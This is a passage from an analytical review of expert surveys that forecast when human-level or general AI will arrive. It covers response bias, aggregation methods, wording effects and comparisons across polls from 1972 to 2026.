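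A shift of eight to ten years is modest for this kind of forecast. Many respondents also seem to think in round decades, as Sandberg and Bostrom noticed in an earlier poll, so a median can jump from 2040 to 2050 if just a few of them change their answers. Müller and Bostrom allowed for some of this by writing in their summary that the experts saw an even chance "around 2040-2050". The PT-AI group, which included many critics of AI, gave almost the same year as the technical researchers in EETN and TOP100.

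The AGI group affected the forecast of superintelligence much more. Its members gave a median probability of 90 percent that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, against 50 to 60 percent in the other groups. Without them, by the same reasoning as before, the overall figure of 75 percent would fall to between 50 and 60 percent. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome would fall from 18 to about 12 percent.

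People who consider general AI hopeless rarely attend a conference devoted to building it, so the AGI group's optimism is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field. The group could still be right, and its members may have thought about the subject longer than anyone else in the sample. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the surveys then available. He found that in most of them the participants were mostly not AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by any objective criterion. Only the TOP100 part of this survey avoided all three problems, so by his assessment the best evidence about expert opinion in 2013 came from its 29 answers.

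### Dreyfus's refusal and the silent majority

More than two thirds of the people invited did not answer. If sceptics about HLMI were less willing than others to answer, the results would make experts look more confident than they were. Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this by asking people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer the questionnaire. He had been a leading critic of AI since he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even drawing up the questions was biased and a waste of time. They published his reply with his permission and called it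 characteristic.

Dreyfus could have ticked "never" for all three dates, but that would have recorded only his forecast, not his objection that the questions took a confused idea seriously. Respondents then had to assume that HLMI would exist, and could reject that assumption only in the comment box. Refusing was reasonable for someone with his views, but it left one of the field's best-known sceptics out of the results.

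Other people may have had more ordinary reasons for not responding. About 15 of the 88 people in the PT-AI group, for instance, had taken part in a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of them did not respond.

To find out what the experts who hadn't replied thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of the 28 answered. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they couldn't tell which of its members had replied.

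The two from TOP100 expected HLMI very soon. Müller and Bostrom published only the differences from the group's earlier results, but these imply average answers of 2015 for the 10 percent year, 2025 for the 50 percent year and 2030 for the 90 percent year. The one from PT-AI was far more doubtful and gave a 90 percent year in the 2240s. The two published differences for this person's 50 percent year disagree, so it was either 2083 or 2103.

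Müller and Bostrom admitted that three answers were too few for a confident judgement, but said they had found no support for the worry that the experts who hadn't responded expected HLMI later. Muehlhauser thought the two replies from TOP100 were at least some evidence against it, but they are very weak evidence. If 70 percent of the non-respondents in TOP100 would have given a year later than 2050, the group's median, for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, two people drawn from them at random would still both give an earlier year 9 percent of the time. The two who replied also weren't a random draw, because 15 others had ignored the same pressure to respond, and someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would be especially likely to ignore it.

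The reply from PT-AI suggests the opposite. It was earlier than the group's mean but later than its median at every level of probability, and for the 50 percent year it was later than the median by decades. A few very distant dates had pulled the mean far into the future, so answering earlier than the mean does not make someone an optimist.

Because 71 of the hundred most cited researchers did not reply, the true median for all hundred could have been almost any year. If 60 of the 71 would have named a year after 2200, the overall median would also have been after 2200. Nothing suggests that so many held that view, but a check with two replies cannot rule it out.

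### Earlier polls

Forecasts of this kind go back to June 1972, when ten researchers and industry figures met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, describes how the organizer, the British AI researcher Donald Michie, gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. Michie later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human, and the longest options were 50 years and more than 50.

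Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, so the figures are almost certainly numbers of people. That reading also fits AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which describes respondents as split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

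The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, or 2022. Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw only a 10 percent chance of HLMI by that same year. Grace cites Michie's poll as evidence against the common belief that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in about twenty years. In most later surveys the median was only thirty to forty years away, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors. When Michie asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

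The most sceptical of the earlier polls took place in July 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference celebrating the 1956 summer project that gave the field its name. Moor (2006) reports in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that the event also set out to project where AI was going. Participants voted with wireless devices, and 41 percent thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41 percent thought it would take more than fifty years.

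This result needs some care because, although the audience included prominent researchers, AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a warning from Muehlhauser that many of the voters were probably students. He also suspected that some took "every aspect" to include consciousness. Two other votes from the same day support the idea that the wording mattered. Twenty-one percent of participants answered "never" when asked how soon people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and only 14 percent did when asked the same about the brain's architecture (how its control is organized). Someone who thinks science will one day know enough to simulate thought may still doubt that anyone will simulate everything else about the mind.

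The two polls closest to Müller and Bostrom's were smaller and drew on people already interested in general AI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report the 2009 conference poll described earlier. The respondents disagreed strongly about both the dates of the main milestones and their order. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median 10 and 90 percent years for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 and 2075, on either side of the 50 percent year of 2040. Imagining an extra $100 billion of funding changed the dates by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some forms offered them $1 billion.)

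Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 answers at an Oxford conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41 percent (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They set a higher standard than the later survey, asking about machines that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such machines were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The 50 percent year is only ten years later than in the survey of 2012–13, but the 90 percent year is 75 years later. The higher standard may explain part of the difference, since an expert could be nearly certain that machines will do most jobs but much less certain that they will ever do creative science.

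This poll also helps explain the AGI group's answers about good and bad outcomes. Its participants, too, gave more weight to the extremes than to the middle. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals thought both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome were quite likely, so the pattern didn't reflect a split between two opposing camps.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for the chance that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a contest to be decided within weeks. The median estimate was 64.5 percent, and Watson won. One result cannot show whether the group was good at forecasting. They described the poll as informal and the group as self-selected, and advised readers to treat the results with great caution.

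| Year | Poll | Answers | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | About 63 | Intelligence at adult human level | 50 years (2022) |
| 2006 | AI@50 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years; 41% "never" |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
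| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |

The last three polls agree well but are not independent. All three relied heavily on people who go to conferences about general AI, and Müller and Bostrom say that the people polled in 2009 and 2011 overlapped significantly. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* treats the similarity of such results mostly as evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions.

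### From opinions to a recommendation

Müller and Bostrom set out only to "gauge the perception" of experts. But they then treated the experts' view that superintelligence is likely in a few decades, and quite possibly bad, as "reason enough" to start research on it.

"Likely" in "a few decades" describes some of the experts' views much better than others. Someone who gave the AGI group's median answer to every question would see a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2065 and a 90 percent chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years. If the second figure holds whenever HLMI arrives, the chance that superintelligence exists by 2095 is at least 81 percent. Someone who gave the TOP100 medians would see a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2070 but only a 50 percent chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years. The same calculation then gives a minimum of 45 percent by 2100.

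In a passage that Dafoe and Russell quote, Bostrom himself wrote that the median estimates put too little probability on later dates. He still wanted the research to begin. What the experts believed doesn't settle whether the case for starting early succeeds.

The researchers at Villa Serbelloni had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They listed dangers such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, and tyrants using computers to watch and coerce people. They then signed a joint statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, without committing to further work on its social effects. Powell considers it disingenuous of them to plead that it was too early, and partly blames threats to their funding. She also criticizes the modern use of forecasts, citing Müller and Bostrom's survey as an example. In her view, researchers both in 1972 and today have concentrated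 on human-level machines and neglected the harms that AI could do before it reaches that level.

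## Expert surveys from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 AI Impacts put questions like Müller and Bostrom's to a much larger population, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, so the results can show whether opinion has changed.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and received 352 responses. Its 2022 survey drew on the same conferences and received 738 responses. For the 2023 survey, it added four more publication venues, contacted about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses.

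AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, about half of Müller and Bostrom's, but AI Impacts did more to keep opinions about AI from influencing who answered. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each.

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The sample therefore included few enthusiasts for the subject, unlike the one Müller and Bostrom drew from a conference on general AI. The drawback is that most of the forecasts came from people who had never studied the question at length.

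In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the first group forecast it in 30 years and the second in 74. Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer the 2023 survey, so AI Impacts thinks a representative sample would have given an earlier date.

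### From three answers to one curve

Müller and Bostrom reported medians, but AI Impacts combines the answers into a single curve showing the probability that HLMI will exist by any given year. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability for this curve.

The researchers first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Statisticians often use gamma distributions for waiting times because they begin at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. A shape, *k*, and a scale, *θ*, determine the curve, and a larger *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The probability density at *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*).

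If a researcher gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 3 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 66, a gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* of about 29 years fits these answers almost perfectly. It describes someone who thinks that HLMI, if it hasn't already arrived, has about a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. A higher *k* suits someone who thinks HLMI is very unlikely at first and then likely around a particular date. Some answers don't fit well. For instance, no gamma curve passes through 5, 20 and 200 years, so the fitted curve can only approximate them.

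The researchers then average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI will exist within *t* years, and so on for all *n* respondents, the combined forecast is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

The published 50 percent year is the year in which *F* reaches 50 percent. One extreme answer has little influence on it, because a respondent who names the year 5000 can lower the average for 2050 no more than one who gives HLMI no chance by 2050.

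This date is not the same as the median respondent's 50 percent year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 40 and 15 percent, the average is 50 percent, so the combined 50 percent year is 2047. But two of the three think HLMI will probably not exist by then, so the median of their 50 percent years would be later. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), calls the survey's 2047 date a "median estimate", which could lead readers to confuse the two.

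The early part of the curve is even easier to misread. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. The average would be 10 percent if every researcher gave HLMI that chance, but also if one in five gave it a 50 percent chance and the rest gave it zero.

Gamma curves also cannot represent "never", because they all eventually approach 100 percent. The method can only treat someone who thinks HLMI is impossible as someone who expects an extremely long wait. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices that another analyst might make differently.

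### The forecasts from 2016 to 2024

The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put a 50 percent chance on its arrival by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38, mostly because six years had passed between the surveys.

A separate survey in late 2019 produced a similar date. Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and her colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers, mostly recent NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every, or almost every, task people can do now. Zhang's team also resurveyed a small group who had answered in 2016. That group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

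The 2023 survey put the 50 percent year at 2047. It came only fourteen months after the 2022 survey, but in that time OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and AI had become a subject of open letters and government hearings. The new venues do not explain the shift, because the 58 percent of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found the change highly significant among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities.

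The same researchers changed their forecasts for specific tasks far less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of the tasks. AI Impacts had also asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of those to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

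So researchers did not arrive at the thirteen-year shift by adding up faster progress on particular tasks. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded them that the later steps to HLMI would be easier, even if the next few tasks would take about as long as they had thought. A less flattering explanation is that the general mood can sway a forecast about every human task more easily than one about folding laundry, because the broader forecast is based on fewer details.

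Respondents still disagreed widely. The uncertainty band around the combined curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but only because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of average opinion.

Respondents in these broader samples had views about what would follow HLMI that were closer to those of Müller and Bostrom's most cited researchers than to those of their respondents from the conferences on general AI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance that they would within thirty. The most cited researchers had put the thirty-year chance at 50 percent, and the conference group had put it at 90 percent. The average probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 9 percent in 2023, close to the 8 percent among the most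 cited researchers and far below the conference group's 24 percent. The median was 5 percent in 2023 and 2 percent in Zhang's survey.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and posted the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

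### The AAAI survey: a question about method

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The AAAI panel asked about a method, not a date, so its result is not a forecast that general AI is far away. A researcher who believes that today's systems lack a reliable way to learn from experience, but that someone will probably invent one within ten years, would answer "very unlikely" to the AAAI question and could still name 2040 as her 50 percent year for HLMI. A colleague who thinks that scaling will work but will need eighty years of better chips would belong to the minority of at most 24 percent, yet expect general AI much later than she does.

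The AAAI result is consistent with the AI Impacts dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, too, respondents' views on research methods showed no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

The result has some bearing on when general AI might arrive. If general AI depends on a missing idea, nobody can estimate its arrival by extending present trends in computing power and spending, so forecasts should cover a wider range of years. But the idea could come early as well as late, and AI systems might help find it.

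The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. Todd attributes recent progress to training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving a model more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent who took scaling to mean only training on more data could have answered "unlikely" and still expected major progress from the other three.

### LEAP's forecasts of spring 2026

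LEAP surveys its panel in rounds called waves. It began in 2025 with 339 experts, according to its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, a wider range of professions than AI Impacts covers.

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median estimates were a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

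These dates assume that the agreement comes by 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of agreement is roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. It would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s, which is the date to compare with AI Impacts' 2047. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 percent that the agreement comes by 2100, and a median year of 2047 if it does.

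A question about what panelists will agree on has a definite answer, even though people dispute what counts as AGI. But if the experts are slow to accept that AGI has arrived, their agreement will come years after it. It is also easy to mistake forecasts of opinion for forecasts of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* contained an error of this kind, which the institute corrected after readers pointed it out.

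Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

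Expectations rose modestly among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

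On average, the experts in Wave 8 gave a 35 percent probability to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, which adds up to a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039 that AGI exists. The experts evidently think that AI can transform society without first matching professionals in every kind of desk work.

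Later waves of LEAP focused on the consequences of AI rather than on dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which was about dangers such as cybercrime and catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Wave 10 was about possible gains in health, wealth and happiness.

### Which dates can be compared

| Survey | When asked | Sample | Milestone | 50% year |
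|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 authors, two conferences | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | 524 researchers, mostly authors from the same two conferences | Machines able to do every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 authors, two conferences | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | HLMI, 2016 definition | 2047 |
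| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | Expert panel, 339 members at its start | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

The three AI Impacts dates can be compared directly because the surveys used the same definition, questions and method of combining answers. Zhang's date is nearly comparable. Her team surveyed the same kind of researcher but used a slightly easier standard, "almost every" task rather than every task.

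The LEAP experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, so their dates can be compared with each other. Neither group's dates can extend the AI Impacts series to 2026, because the people, the milestone and the form of the question all changed. The difference between 2047 and 2050 therefore doesn't show that experts have become a little more cautious since 2023.

The LEAP date is still surprisingly late. LEAP's AGI does not have to do physical work and can cost more than human labour, so it should arrive before HLMI. Two and a half years of rapid progress had also passed since the 2023 survey. Economists and policy researchers may expect slower progress than machine-learning researchers do. The wording may also matter, because LEAP defines AGI by occupations, and AI Impacts has always received much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

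### Shorter forecasts from laboratories and volunteers

People who run AI companies usually give much earlier dates. According to LEAP's founding report, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), company leaders forecast systems that will cure all diseases and replace whole classes of jobs by the 2030s. In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then is December 2032. The next month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026.

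Both men were describing what could happen, and added that it might take longer. Their remarks are therefore closer to a survey's 10 percent year than to its 50 percent year, the year by which respondents think HLMI is as likely as not. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, so company leaders and ordinary researchers differ less than a comparison of 2026 with 2047 suggests.

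Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else. They also need investors to believe the technology will soon be immensely valuable, and a person who expected slow progress would be less likely to found an AI company.

Their employees also expect rapid progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults and found that 91 percent of staff, but only 39 percent of the public, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, because a programmer at an AI company and a nurse do very different work.

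*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing such research. That request is hard to explain as an attempt to impress investors, but the signatories are presumably more worried than colleagues who did not sign, and perhaps expect faster progress.

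For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies in August and September 2025. The researchers from universities were more sceptical than those from companies that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

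Outside the companies, the earliest dates come from people who volunteer forecasts about AI. In a survey by AI Digest and AI Futures, groups that publish forecasts and explanations of AI progress, the median forecast was 2030. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

Some of these forecasters are very well informed, but people who expect general AI soon have more reason to predict its date. The milestones also differ. For instance, AI Futures also forecasts an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point long before any machine could do the work of a surgeon or an accountant.

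Forecasting skill alone does not seem to lead people to predict a date around 2030. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, gave a median of 2043. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters, who qualified through their forecasting records rather than an interest in AI, gave 2047.

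## How far expert forecasts can be trusted

The survey dates bear on AI ethics only if they are evidence about when general AI will come, and not merely a record of what researchers believe. People who cite the dates usually rely on an argument from expertise, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers know their field.
2. Knowing a field helps people to date a breakthrough in it.
3. The researchers' answers report settled beliefs.
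4. So their median answer is evidence about when general AI will arrive.

Almost everyone accepts that people who publish at the leading conferences understand present AI systems. It is much less clear whether this understanding helps them predict when a breakthrough will come, or whether they have settled beliefs about the date. Some forecasts can also be checked more directly, because the dates they gave have passed.

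### Failed predictions and financial interests

Floridi tells anyone who trusts expert predictions to "think twice", and in his 2015 article he lists some that failed. In 2004 Bill Gates said that spam would be solved within two years. In 1995 Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the networking technology Ethernet, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

Floridi chose these predictions because they were wrong, so they can't show how often experts err. The two predictions were also wrong in opposite directions, since Gates expected too much of technology and Metcalfe too little. Distrust of experts is therefore no reason to think that general AI will come later than they say.

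Floridi's warning about money is more useful. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi replied that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons" to say that it is. He bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018, and none did. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, about seven years later than the people Schmidt mentioned had expected.

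Some company leaders' forecasts have been further off. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Two months before that deadline, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The institute did not find the same optimism across the industry. It made pairwise comparisons of forecasts by the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its LEAP panel. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about employees of those companies, who have the most to gain.

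### Whether knowing AI helps to date general AI

Nobody has been able to learn from experience how far to trust their forecasts of general AI, as a weather forecaster can by checking hundreds of forecasts against the next day's weather. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of general AI against which to calibrate new ones. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress.

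Researchers with similar technical knowledge also give very different dates. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 44 years sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Differences in knowledge of machine learning are unlikely to explain that gap.

Floridi jokes that believers in superintelligence prefer dates close enough to worry about but so distant that no one will be around to be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested two suspicions of this kind on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. They found no sign that people predict it will arrive just before their own deaths, but the most common prediction, regardless of when people made it, was 15 to 25 years ahead.

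Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would have badly damaged the argument from expertise if true. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. As a result, some people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

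Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers, 47 percent among futurists and 13 percent among everyone else. The data, which he called "incredibly sparse", tentatively suggest that such predictions are most common among people committed to building general AI and much less common in the wider field, from which AI Impacts draws its respondents.

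A forecaster can keep pushing back her predicted date without reasoning badly. Suppose she thinks that HLMI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. In 2023 she would say it has an even chance of arriving by 2043. If it still hadn't arrived by 2033, she would say 2053, without having changed her mind about anything. Her readers should worry instead that no event seems able to change her estimate of the yearly chance.

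In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so respondents were not simply giving the same number of years each time. They may have been reacting to the publicity around ChatGPT as much as to its abilities.

### One question asked in two ways

An expert with a settled belief about when HLMI will arrive should give consistent answers however a survey asks the question. Someone who thinks the chance will reach 50 percent in 2045 should name 2045 when asked for the year it reaches 50 percent, and should answer "50 percent" when asked how likely HLMI is by 2045.

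AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two question wordings, and the answers fail this test. In 2023, the people asked to name years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked for probabilities at set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two.

Respondents saw one of the two wordings at random, so the two halves are unlikely to have differed much in what they knew about AI. The wording therefore produced most or all of the gap. Grace and colleagues found that giving respondents fixed years led to later forecasts in 2016 and 2022 as well. People without a firm view may be influenced by the numbers in the question, so a list of dates extending fifty years ahead may make a distant answer seem reasonable.

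The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. Comparisons with other surveys are riskier. Müller and Bostrom asked people only to name years, which leads to earlier dates, so their median of 2040 might have been much later if they had asked for probabilities.

AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI but far below the 93 years they gave for the full automation of labour. Allowing for acceleration would have shortened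 the projection, since 60 percent of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17 percent thought it had been slower.

Respondents' forecasts are more than blind guesses, and most ways of asking yield dates in the middle decades of this century. But respondents form their answers when asked, rather than reporting a date they already had in mind, and those answers depend on the question.

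### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The people who run a survey can also misread its answers. In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match for reality.

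The average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would receive 23 percent of the votes. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, because a candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have a much higher chance than that of winning the election.

Two imaginary panelists could both answer 23 percent while expecting different futures. The first is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, in which 23 percent of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest will not. The second thinks there is a 23 percent chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He would also answer 23 percent if he reported the average share he expects, even though she gives no chance to such dramatic changes.

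A coauthor of the report at first defended the probabilities. Asking people to predict a group's later verdict is an established technique, and it lets an institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. But the institute changed its wording, and now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's question about AGI in spring 2026 avoided the problem, because panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

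Some readers also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The panel had no slower option, so anyone who expected progress to stall had to pick "slow" as the nearest match. The results can't distinguish them from panelists who expected exactly what the scenario described.

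### Forecasts of test scores

Although it is too early to check forecasts of general AI, researchers have also forecast abilities that may contribute to it, and many of those dates have passed. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in Asterisk, graded the milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and warned that such grading is hard and subjective. The results were mixed. The article judged that AI could transcribe accented speech as well as a human in 2022, four years before the median forecast, but could not yet handle telephone banking as well as a human, which researchers had expected by 2022.

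More recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The institute's panel then underestimated progress on a set of hard programming problems too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. However, the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

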